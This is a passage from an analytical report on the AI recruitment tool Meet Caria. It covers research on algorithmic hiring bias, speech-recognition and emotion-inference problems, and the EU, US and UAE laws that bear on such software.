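Kaya and Bogers (2026), in *Human, Algorithm, or Both?*, calculated similar ratios for Jobindex, Denmark's largest job portal, where recruiters search a database of more than 180,000 CVs. This is close to what aFinder does, though the recruiters contact the candidates themselves. The study covers 58,765 vacancies over 27 months:

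| Who chose the candidates | Women's selection rate relative to men's |
|---|---|
| AI alone (its top recommendations) | 0.70 |
| Recruiters alone | 0.81 |
| Recruiters who first looked at the AI's list | 0.85 |

The AI did worst, possibly because it had learned from a period when recruiters could still see candidates' names and photos. Recruiters who used its list and then searched for more people did best. But recruiters chose when to use the list, so the vacancies where they used it may have differed from those where they didn't.

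### Does a human decision fix the problem?

The Danish results suggest that recruiters can correct some of an AI's bias. Even among the people recruiters contacted directly from the AI's recommendations, the ratio was 0.79, compared with 0.70 for the AI's top choices.

Other evidence is less reassuring. *BiasLab* (2026) cites an experiment in which people saw recommendations from a racially biased AI and chose the candidates it favoured up to 90% of the time. Without the AI, they chose candidates from different groups at equal rates. Kaya and Bogers also mention research in which recruiters seemed to "fall asleep at the wheel" when they had AI help.

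The difference may come from how much work the recruiter does. At Jobindex, recruiters viewed about 106 CVs per vacancy and ran their own searches. A Caria customer who opens only the highest-scoring reports would be far less likely to notice a good candidate the software had scored low. As a simple safeguard, customers could review a random sample of low-scoring interviews without seeing the scores first.

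### Accents and speech disabilities

Caria has to turn speech into text before it can judge an answer, so transcription errors may become scoring errors. In *Racial disparities in automated speech recognition* (2020), Koenecke and colleagues tested systems from Amazon, Apple, Google, IBM and Microsoft, which on average got about 35% of words wrong for Black speakers and 19% for white speakers. Speech recognition has improved a lot since then, but the study shows that a single accuracy figure can hide differences between groups.

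Meet Caria claims its transcripts are more than 95% accurate. An average of 95% could mean 97% accuracy for four fifths of candidates and 87% for the rest. The transcript of a 3,000-word interview would then have about 90 wrong words for a candidate in the first group and about 390 for one in the second. If the second group were mostly people with a particular accent, the software could repeatedly miss details that would have earned them a higher score.

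The experiment in the Philippines doesn't settle this. Jabarian and Henkel describe the Philippine accent as close to a typical American one, and the jobs required fluent English. Caria offers interviews in 27 languages, and the software's accuracy could vary by language as well as by accent.

HireVue, a competitor, doesn't use AI to score an interview if it expects the transcript to be less than 70% accurate, according to its *AI scored ranked recommendations*. The threshold is low, since up to three words in ten could be wrong, but it prevents AI from scoring the worst transcripts. Candidates can also refuse AI scoring. Meet Caria's help articles don't mention a minimum transcript accuracy.

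Disabilities raise a further problem that a perfect transcript wouldn't solve. A person who stammers may take longer to begin an answer, which Caria measures. Someone who uses a speech device may sound flat, and a deaf candidate may need to read the questions or use an interpreter. These candidates need another way to show their skills. A fair test of Caria would include them and compare their scores with the scores trained human interviewers give the same answers.

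### Can software hear confidence?

Software can measure how loudly or quickly someone speaks. It is harder to infer from this that the person is confident, and harder still to infer that a confident person will do the job well. Meet Caria's "behavioral cues" depend on the first inference, and using them to choose candidates depends on both.

Some evidence suggests that machines can imitate human judgements. Aka and colleagues cite two studies in which software analysed what people said and how they behaved in video interviews, and scored them about as reliably as human raters did. But human raters may be too impressed by a confident manner, and software that agrees with them would repeat the mistake.

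The case against reading emotions from faces is stronger. *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (Barrett et al., 2019) reviews the research and concludes that people express the same emotion in different ways, and that one expression can accompany several emotions. An applicant who frowns during an interview could be uncomfortable, concentrating or bothered by sunlight on the screen. Meet Caria doesn't say whether it analyses faces, so this objection may not apply.

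Its count of filler words has little support either. Jabarian and Henkel checked whether eight features of applicants' speech predicted job offers after human interviews. Those that did included a rich vocabulary and more back-and-forth with the interviewer, but not filler words. Recruiters who hire people to talk on the phone don't seem to care about "um", so an employer hiring a developer probably has little reason to count it.

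*From Matching Models to Recruiting Agents* (2026), a review of AI recruitment systems, warns that even a fluent AI interview can reward a communication style that has nothing to do with job performance. How applicants speak matters in some jobs, such as sales. For jobs where it doesn't, an employer could reduce the risk by setting the communication weight to zero, provided Caria doesn't also let tone affect the other scores.

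Candidates may object to the software even if it is accurate. *Skin-Deep Bias* (Lau, Stark and colleagues, 2026) cites research in which people who faced emotion analysis in video interviews considered it unjust.

### The avatar's appearance

Lau and colleagues also ran the experiment closest to Caria's format. In it, 215 people had a simulated job interview with a realistic avatar that responded in real time. The avatar was Black or white and male or female. Everyone then received the same scripted rejection, so the study measured how people felt about the process, not how well it selected applicants.

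Participants were more likely to suspect ethnic bias when the avatar's race differed from their own. They also thought the process was less fair when they matched the avatar in only race or only gender than when they matched it in both or neither. This second result is odd and needs replicating before anyone designs a product around it. An earlier study with pre-recorded avatars found no overall effect of the avatar's race or gender on perceived fairness.

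In its setup guide, Meet Caria tells employers to match the avatar to their company culture, with a casual avatar for a start-up and a formal one for a corporation. The guide doesn't cover race or gender. Letting candidates choose the avatar might help, although Lau and colleagues didn't test that.

### When applicants use AI too

Applicants now use AI to write their CVs and cover letters, which makes those documents less useful to employers. *AI evaluators favor job applications written by certain AI models* (Pagan, Ebling and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of Freelancer.com in which widespread AI writing led employers to hire the most capable workers 19% less often. This is a good argument for interviews, where candidates have to explain what they know.

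AI evaluators may also prefer text written by AI. In *AI Self-preferencing in Algorithmic Hiring*, Xu, Li and Jiang (2025) had several language models write their own versions of 2,245 human-written CVs, then asked the models to compare them with the originals. Most models strongly favoured their own versions, even after the researchers controlled for quality. In simulated hiring for 24 occupations, applicants who used the same model as the employer were 23 to 60% more likely to be shortlisted than equally qualified people who wrote their own CVs.

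The advantage is smaller when everybody uses AI. Pagan and colleagues had 11 models write cover letters for 500 candidates and nine models score them from 1 to 10. The largest average gain from any writing model was 0.45 points when the evaluators saw only the letters, and 0.12 points when they also saw the CVs. Still, with the worst combination of models, about two out of 25 strong candidates lost their place to weaker ones because of the model they had used. Small models that run free on a laptop did worst, so applicants who can't pay for AI may be at a disadvantage.

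These experiments used written applications. There seems to be no published test of whether AI interviewers also give higher scores to spoken answers that another AI wrote, but they could easily do so, because they probably judge a transcript. A chatbot could listen to Caria's questions while the candidate reads its answers aloud from a second screen. Someone who did this well might use fewer filler words and sound better prepared than an honest candidate who stopped to think.

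Other systems check for this. In the second developer experiment, micro1's software gave a pass label only to candidates who scored at least 70% on an automatic supervision check. MeetCaria's setup guide doesn't list a similar check. The company's best defence may be the extra follow-up questions in the "deep" setting, since a script is less useful when the next question depends on the last answer. But candidates could also use a fast chatbot to answer follow-ups, so an employer would still need to test important skills in a live interview before making an offer.

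## Which laws apply to a product like this?

Caria faces different rules in each of the three regions where Meet Caria says it has clients. The European Union's are the most detailed. Its AI Act treats software that finds or scores job candidates as high-risk, although most of the duties this creates don't start until 2 December 2027. The Act already bans inferring applicants' emotions from their voice or face, and whether the ban covers Caria's tone analysis depends on how the feature works. In the United States, employers have to follow state and city laws that vary by location, while the United Arab Emirates relies mostly on general data protection and employment law.

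### Why the EU calls recruitment AI high-risk

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, bans a few uses of AI and sets strict requirements for a longer list of high-risk uses. That list covers eight areas, including education, border control and employment. The Act also applies to foreign companies that sell in the EU, so being American does not exempt Meet Caria.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) explain why recruitment is on the high-risk list. Hiring is the main way into the labour market, so a bad decision can damage someone's career and income. Employers also know much more about the job and the other candidates than an applicant does, and software can repeat past discrimination against women, older people or disabled people. The Commission took comments on the draft until 23 July 2026 and planned to finalise the guidelines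 by the end of the year, according to *EU Commission publishes draft guidelines on high-risk AI* (Angene, 2026).

Two of the draft's examples, both of which the Commission classifies as high-risk, closely resemble Caria. In one, a recruitment agency uses AI to search social media, professional sites and its own CV databases for people who meet a recruiter's criteria, as aFinder does. In the other, software scores applicants' written or oral answers and ranks the applicants for the next stage. According to a footnote, this software could also process video and audio and talk to the applicant through an avatar, which would make it very similar to aRecruiter.

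aHunter is a less obvious case. The Act exempts some systems that only perform a narrow procedural task, prepare for a human assessment or improve work that a person has already finished, and sending a message could be such a task. But aHunter also chooses whom to contact, and the Commission counts the identification of potential applicants as recruitment. The draft also treats linked components as one system if their joint output influences a decision. Meet Caria therefore couldn't avoid the rules by selling its three tools separately while they still worked together.

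The customer's final say doesn't change the classification either, because the software only has to appreciably influence the decision, for example by putting some applicants ahead of others. Even a customer who ignored the scores could be influenced by a Pro feature that compares two or three candidates' answers and reports who was best at solving problems. The exemptions also don't cover any system that profiles people, and profiling includes automatically evaluating how well someone is likely to do a job.

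Automatic job descriptions, a newer Caria feature listed by Toolradar, might be exempt. The Commission would exempt software that only writes up tasks and qualifications a recruiter has already chosen. The exemption would not apply if Caria worked out the necessary qualifications itself or went on to judge candidates against them.

### When the EU's duties start

The European Union's high-risk rules for recruitment software were due to apply from 2 August 2026. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), better known as the digital omnibus on AI, postponed them because the technical standards and national authorities that companies needed weren't ready. The change entered into force on 27 July, six days before the old deadline, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI*.

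The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* gives the current dates, four of which matter for Caria:

| Date | What starts to apply | Part of Caria affected |
|---|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans, including the one on inferring emotions at work | Possibly the tone analysis |
| 2 August 2026 | Transparency rules, with enforcement of these and the bans | The AI interview |
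| 2 December 2026 | Marking of AI-generated content, for certain systems already on sale before August | The avatar's voice and video |
| 2 December 2027 | High-risk rules | Searching, ranking, interviewing and scoring |

The transparency rules require a provider to make sure people know they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious. Meet Caria's template invitation already describes the interview as "AI-powered", so this duty should be easy to fulfil. Software that generates speech or video must also label its output in a form that other software can detect. If Meet Caria rents its avatars from another company, that company may already add the label.

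The Act's high-risk rules generally apply to systems sold before the rules take effect only if their design changes significantly afterwards. Meet Caria could in theory avoid the rules for a while by leaving Caria as it was in November 2027. But a young company has to keep changing its software, and replacing the model that scores candidates could well count as a significant change.

### What Meet Caria and its customers would have to do

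Under the Act, Meet Caria has duties as the provider of the system, and an employer that uses Caria has its own duties as the deployer.

From December 2027, a provider must manage the system's risks, check its data for bias, keep technical documentation and design the software so that people can oversee it. Before selling the system, the provider must also assess whether it meets the requirements. Providers of recruitment software can do this assessment themselves. The provider must then register the system in an EU database, and a company based outside the EU must appoint a representative there.

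The provider also has to state in its instructions how accurate the system is and how it measured that accuracy. Meet Caria would therefore need to define a match and give evidence for its claim of "94.7% match accuracy". It would also have to explain known risks to particular groups, and the claim "No bias" would be unlikely to meet that requirement.

The omnibus makes some of this easier. The original Act let companies with fewer than ten staff and low turnover set up a simpler quality management system, and the EU has now extended that option to all small and medium-sized companies. If Toolradar is right that Meet Caria has six employees, it probably qualified already. Its customers gain more from a change to the rules on bias testing. Checking whether Caria scores ethnic minorities or disabled people lower requires knowing which candidates belong to those groups, and European law tightly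 restricts the use of such data. The AI Act gave providers of high-risk systems a limited right to use it for bias checks, and the omnibus extends that right to deployers, with the same safeguards.

Deployers must follow the provider's instructions, put a competent person in charge of oversight and keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months. They must also tell people when they use high-risk AI to make decisions about them, according to Taylor Wessing's *Obligations on deployers*. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires employers to inform affected workers and their representatives before using such a system at the workplace. This could matter at a company that uses Caria to fill jobs from its own staff.

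Rejected candidates also get a new right. The Austrian regulator RTR's *Deployer obligations* explains that people can ask the deployer for a clear account of the AI's role in a decision that significantly harms them. A React developer who scored 75 when the cut-off was 76 could ask the employer how the score affected her rejection. The employer could answer properly only if Meet Caria had explained what the score measures.

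A deployer can also take on the provider's duties, for example by selling a high-risk system under its own name or substantially changing it. On the Pro plan and above, MeetCaria lets customers add their logo and colours to the interview. This probably doesn't make an employer a provider, but the Act mentions putting one's name or trademark on a system, so the contract should say who remains responsible.

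### Does the emotion ban cover Caria's tone analysis?

Article 5 of the AI Act bans systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and schools. Wolters Kluwer's *The Prohibition of AI Emotion Recognition Technologies in the Workplace* lists four conditions that must all be met for the ban to apply: someone sells or uses the system, it infers emotions, this happens in a workplace or school, and there is no medical or safety reason. Meet Caria sells its tone analysis for choosing staff, so the first and fourth conditions are met.

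Under the Commission's 2025 guidelines, the ban covers interviews even though applicants aren't yet at work, because "workplace" is read broadly to include everything from recruitment to dismissal. HCAMag's *EU's new AI Act restricts emotion recognition systems in workplaces* likewise reports that employers can't use these systems on applicants or on staff in their probation period.

The remaining question is whether Caria infers emotions in the legal sense. The Act covers emotions and intentions that software infers from biometric data, which here means measurements of someone's body or behaviour. Such data can come from a face, voice, posture or typing rhythm, but not from written text, even if its language is emotional. Technology's Legal Edge's *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (2025) illustrates another limit. Software may observe that "the candidate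 is smiling" but may not conclude that "the candidate is happy". The Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under EU AI Act* applies the same distinction to a raised voice or a whisper, which software may detect but not use to infer an emotion.

Meet Caria's own description goes beyond observation. Ishaq writes in *Replays & Transcripts*, the company's help article on recordings, that the AI "detects emotional tone throughout interview". The article defines "positive" as enthusiastic or confident, and "negative" as frustrated or uncertain. Enthusiasm and frustration are plainly emotions. Confidence is more debatable, but the guidelines interpret emotion broadly, including boredom and attentiveness.

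It is less clear what data the feature uses. The article describes it among the transcript features, which suggests that it analyses words. But in the article on aRecruiter, MeetCaria lists "tone, confidence, clarity" separately from the transcript and the text of the answers, which points towards the voice. The results under the 2025 guidelines would be:

| What Caria might do | Likely result in the EU |
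|---|---|
| Label the tone from the words in the transcript | Outside the ban, but still part of a high-risk system |
| Label the tone from pitch, volume or speaking rhythm | Banned |
| Label the tone from facial expressions | Banned |
| Combine words with voice or face | Probably banned, because biometric data contributes to the label |
| Count "um" and "you know" in the transcript | Outside the ban if it stops at counting |
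| Time the pause before an answer | Outside the ban as a measurement, but doubtful if the software then labels the person confident or unsure |

The last case is doubtful because the guidelines treat typing rhythm as biometric, and speech rhythm is similar. Meet Caria's article interprets quick and slow answers for recruiters, but it doesn't say whether the software labels individual candidates this way.

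Transcripts could also cause disputes. The guidelines exclude written text, but a transcript starts as a recording of someone's voice. The exclusion should probably apply if the software first removed everything except the words, but a regulator could reasonably disagree if it also marked sighs, hesitation or emphasis.

None of these results is final. *Prohibited practices*, from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, says that each case needs its own assessment and that the guidelines aren't binding. The EU's Court of Justice has final authority to interpret the Act.

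If Caria infers emotions from voices or faces, extra safeguards from either company wouldn't make that legal, because the ban takes priority over the high-risk rules. The candidate's consent wouldn't make it legal either, according to the law firm REVERA, which discusses recordings of employees. The simplest solution would be for Meet Caria to turn the feature off for European interviews, but its setup guide doesn't list a setting for this.

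*Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices* (Pingen, 2025) reports that fines for banned practices go up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The maximum is the higher of the two for large companies and the lower for small ones, so if Meet Caria had annual sales of $500,000, it could be fined at most $35,000. A large employer that used the same feature could be fined far more than Meet Caria. Before interviewing anyone in the EU, customers should therefore get a written answer about which signals the tone analysis uses.

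### European data protection

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) already applies to Caria's searches and interviews. It divides responsibility between a controller, which decides why and how to use personal data, and a processor, which handles data on the controller's behalf. For an interview, the employer is normally the controller and Meet Caria the processor. For the database of 1.2 billion profiles, Meet Caria or its data supplier is probably a controller too, because no employer asked for all those profiles.

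Most people in the database have presumably never heard of Meet Caria. When a company gets someone's personal data from another source, the GDPR generally gives it at most a month to tell that person what data it has, where the data came from and how it will be used. If the company uses the data to contact the person, it must provide this information in the first message at the latest. An aHunter message could link to a notice, but that wouldn't reach people whose profiles a recruiter viewed in aFinder but who were never contacted. Companies are exempt if giving notice would take disproportionate effort, but relying on that exemption is risky for a company that sells access to the profiles.

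A French case shows how a regulator may treat such a business. In December 2024 the data protection authority CNIL fined Kaspr €240,000, about a quarter of Meet Caria's funding round. Kaspr sells a browser extension that finds the contact details of people on LinkedIn. It had collected details that some members had chosen to hide, and it had failed to inform people properly. Caria may get its profiles in a different way, so the case doesn't show that Meet Caria has done anything wrong.

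The GDPR also restricts fully automated decisions that seriously affect people, and its preamble gives online recruitment without human intervention as an example. The law allows them only in limited circumstances, such as with the person's explicit consent. Even then, the person can usually ask for a human to review the decision.

Having a recruiter click "reject" may not be enough to avoid this rule. In a 2023 case about SCHUFA, a German company that calculates credit scores for banks, the Court of Justice held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if the bank relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to an employer that rejects everyone who scores below 76 in Caria, and it could make Meet Caria responsible as well. An employer whose recruiters watch the interviews and regularly overrule the scores would be in a much stronger position. REVERA also recommends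 that a company carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people, before it analyses recordings with AI.

European law lets an employer keep an interview for as long as it can show that it still needs the recording, with no fixed limit. Two years could be reasonable, because a rejected applicant may bring a discrimination claim, and French guidance generally accepts that period for applicants' files. But the employer can't justify the period just by pointing to Caria's default setting, and a full video is more intrusive than a CV. Meet Caria recommends keeping transcripts for "EEOC/legal compliance". The EEOC is the US agency that handles job discrimination, so its requirements wouldn't justify keeping a French applicant's interview.

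In its setup guide, Meet Caria describes the recordings as "GDPR compliant". The company can provide secure storage and a deletion button, but it can't guarantee that customers will handle the recordings lawfully. A hiring manager who downloads a video and keeps it for five years could break the law even if Meet Caria runs its own servers well.

### LinkedIn's own rules

MeetCaria names LinkedIn as aHunter's primary source of candidates and says aHunter also contacts people there. LinkedIn's user agreement forbids members from copying profiles with automated software or sending messages with unauthorised bots. These are contract terms, not laws, but LinkedIn can suspend accounts and sue.

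LinkedIn has done so before, in a court fight that lasted years with hiQ Labs, a company that copied public profiles to help employers predict which staff might leave. In 2022 a US appeals court held that collecting public profiles probably didn't violate the federal law against computer hacking. But later that year a lower court found that hiQ had breached LinkedIn's user agreement, and hiQ accepted a $500,000 judgment, equal to half of what Meet Caria raised.

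Meet Caria could stay within the rules by getting LinkedIn's permission or by buying data from a supplier that has the right to sell it. The company doesn't say whether it has done either. Customers may also want to ask whose account sends the messages, because if aHunter uses a recruiter's own LinkedIn account, the recruiter could lose access to it, along with years of contacts.

### State and city laws in the United States

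Federal discrimination law applies to an employer whether a person or a program rejects the applicant. Several states and cities have added rules for hiring software, and which rules apply usually depends more on where the job is located than on where the software company is registered.

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city has enforced since July 2023, bars employers from using certain hiring tools unless the tools have had an independent bias audit within the past year. Employers must also publish a summary of the results and give candidates who live in the city at least ten business days' notice. For software that gives scores, the auditor calculates the share of people in each group who score above the median and compares the groups with an impact ratio. The law doesn't set a pass mark, so an employer may legally publish a poor result and keep using the software, though the result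 could help an applicant who sues.

The city's rules cover a score only if the employer relies on it alone, gives it more weight than any other factor or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. An employer that treated Caria's score as one of several equal factors might not need an audit. The rules also protect only people who have applied for a job, so they would probably cover aRecruiter but not aFinder's search for people who haven't applied. Meet Caria could pay for one audit and share it with customers, but each employer would still have to make sure the audit met the city's requirements.

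Illinois has had a law on AI video interviews since 2020. Before the interview, an employer must tell applicants that AI may analyse the video, explain how the AI works and what general characteristics it assesses, and get their consent. Meet Caria's template invitation does only a small part of this. If an applicant asks, the employer must delete the video within 30 days and tell everyone who received a copy to do the same. Caria's permanent links and downloads would make that harder. The law refers to videos that applicants record and submit, so there is a little room to argue that it doesn't cover a live conversation with an avatar, but an employer would be unwise to rely on that argument.

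A second Illinois law took effect on 1 January 2026. It prohibits employers from using AI in ways that result in discrimination, even unintentionally, and requires them to tell people when they use AI in hiring decisions. It also bans using postcodes as a substitute for race or another protected characteristic, so an employer that searched for candidates in particular neighbourhoods could break this rule.

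California's regulations on automated hiring decisions took effect on 1 October 2025. They apply existing discrimination law to software and let courts consider whether an employer tested for bias. The regulations state that a system that measures reaction time or analyses tone of voice or facial expressions may discriminate, for example against people with disabilities. Caria measures how long people take to answer and reports on their tone, so a California employer may have to offer some candidates another kind of interview.

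Employers in California must also keep data from these systems for four years, twice as long as Caria stores videos before archiving them. So an employer that hires in California, Illinois and France can't use one storage period for every candidate. It needs to know where each applicant is and which records it can delete.

Colorado's law is the least settled. In 2024 the state passed a broad law that would have required developers and users of high-risk AI to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. Employers would also have had to assess the system's effects and offer people a way to appeal. Lawmakers postponed the start from 1 February to 30 June 2026, then considered a narrower version in their 2026 session. Employers in Colorado are better off relying on the current statute than on guides to the 2024 version.

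### The Workday and Eightfold cases

Two lawsuits test whether applicants can sue the software company as well as the employer. In the first, Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with anxiety and depression, sued Workday in 2023. He said he had applied for more than 100 jobs with employers that used Workday's software and been rejected every time. Some rejections came at night or within an hour, which he argued was a sign that no person had read his application.

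Workday replied that its customers make the hiring decisions and that its software doesn't identify applicants' race, age or disability. In July 2024 a federal judge in California let much of the case continue but dismissed the claim of intentional discrimination. She held that Workday could be liable as the employers' agent if they had given it the traditional job of screening applicants. In May 2025 she allowed other applicants aged 40 and over to join the age discrimination claim as a group. Neither ruling decided whether Workday's software had discriminated against anyone.

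The agent argument could apply to Caria, perhaps more easily than to an ordinary tracking system. Meet Caria advertises software that finds, interviews and scores people, tasks recruiters have traditionally done. California's regulations can similarly treat a company that screens applicants for an employer as the employer's agent. Meet Caria would have a better defence if it only supplied a transcript.

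In the second case, filed in January 2026, two job seekers sued Eightfold AI in California under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, the federal law on credit reports and background checks, and a similar state law. They claim that Eightfold is a consumer reporting agency because it gathers information about applicants and gives employers a score for how well each person suits a job. Such an agency must let people see their reports and correct mistakes. An employer must get the applicant's permission before using a report and provide a copy before rejecting the person because of it.

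Eightfold denies the claims. It says it uses data that candidates have chosen to share or that its customers provide, and that it doesn't scrape social media. This defence might not work as well for Meet Caria, whose software searches LinkedIn, GitHub and X for people who haven't applied. But much of Caria's score comes from an interview where the candidate answers questions directly, which looks less like a credit report.

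The law allows damages of $100 to $1,000 per person for wilful violations, even without proof of financial loss. A group of 2,000 applicants could claim $200,000 to $2 million. The lower figure is a fifth of the $1 million Meet Caria raised.

### The United Arab Emirates

Meet Caria names Du, an Emirati company, as one of its beta users. The UAE's 2021 federal data protection law generally requires consent or another legal reason to process personal data. It lets people object to automated decisions that seriously affect them, but it leaves many details to further regulations.

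Dubai's and Abu Dhabi's international financial centres have their own data protection laws. The Dubai centre also has rules for AI systems that process personal data, including a duty to tell people about those systems, so an employer there could have different duties from one elsewhere in Dubai. Throughout the country, the federal labour law prohibits discrimination by race, sex, religion, national origin or disability in private-sector employment, so a biased score could also cause legal trouble.

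### Small vendor, large employer

Employers can't pass all their legal duties to a software company. The division would look roughly like this:

| Rule | Meet Caria | The employer |
|---|---|---|
| EU high-risk rules | Test, document and register Caria | Oversee it and explain its role in decisions |
| EU emotion ban | Not sell a banned feature | Not use one |
| GDPR | Answer for its profile database and protect interview data | Inform candidates, justify the use of their data and delete it on time |
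| New York City | Help with data for the audit | Make sure there is a valid audit, publish the summary and notify candidates |
| Illinois video law | Delete copies when told to | Explain the AI, get consent and act on deletion requests |
| US discrimination law | Possibly liable as the employer's agent | Liable for its hiring decisions |

A large employer will usually ask its supplier for an indemnity, a promise to pay if the software causes a legal claim. But Meet Caria raised at most $1 million and has been spending it, so it may not be able to pay much. An employer would get better protection from insurance, a current bias audit and the right to switch off individual features. PayPal or Capgemini could probably insist on all three, but a small firm that signs up online would have to accept the standard terms.

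The only available cost estimate covers the EU's high-risk rules. *EU AI Act High-Risk Deadline Extended to 2027* (Mills, 2026) attributes to the European Commission an estimate of €23,850 to €40,400 per system for certain kinds of high-risk AI. At an exchange rate of $1.15 to the euro, that is about $27,000 to $46,000, or 3 to 5% of Meet Caria's $1 million. The company could afford this if its three tools counted as one system. If it had to assess them separately, the cost could reach about $139,000.

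The estimate is second-hand and probably too low for a company starting with little documentation. It also leaves out American audits, legal advice for each new market and staff time to answer customers' questions. With perhaps six employees, Meet Caria might have to take a developer off the product for months to do this work. Waiting until late 2027 would save money now, but large European customers are likely to ask for the evidence earlier, because they won't want to replace their interview software a few months after buying it.
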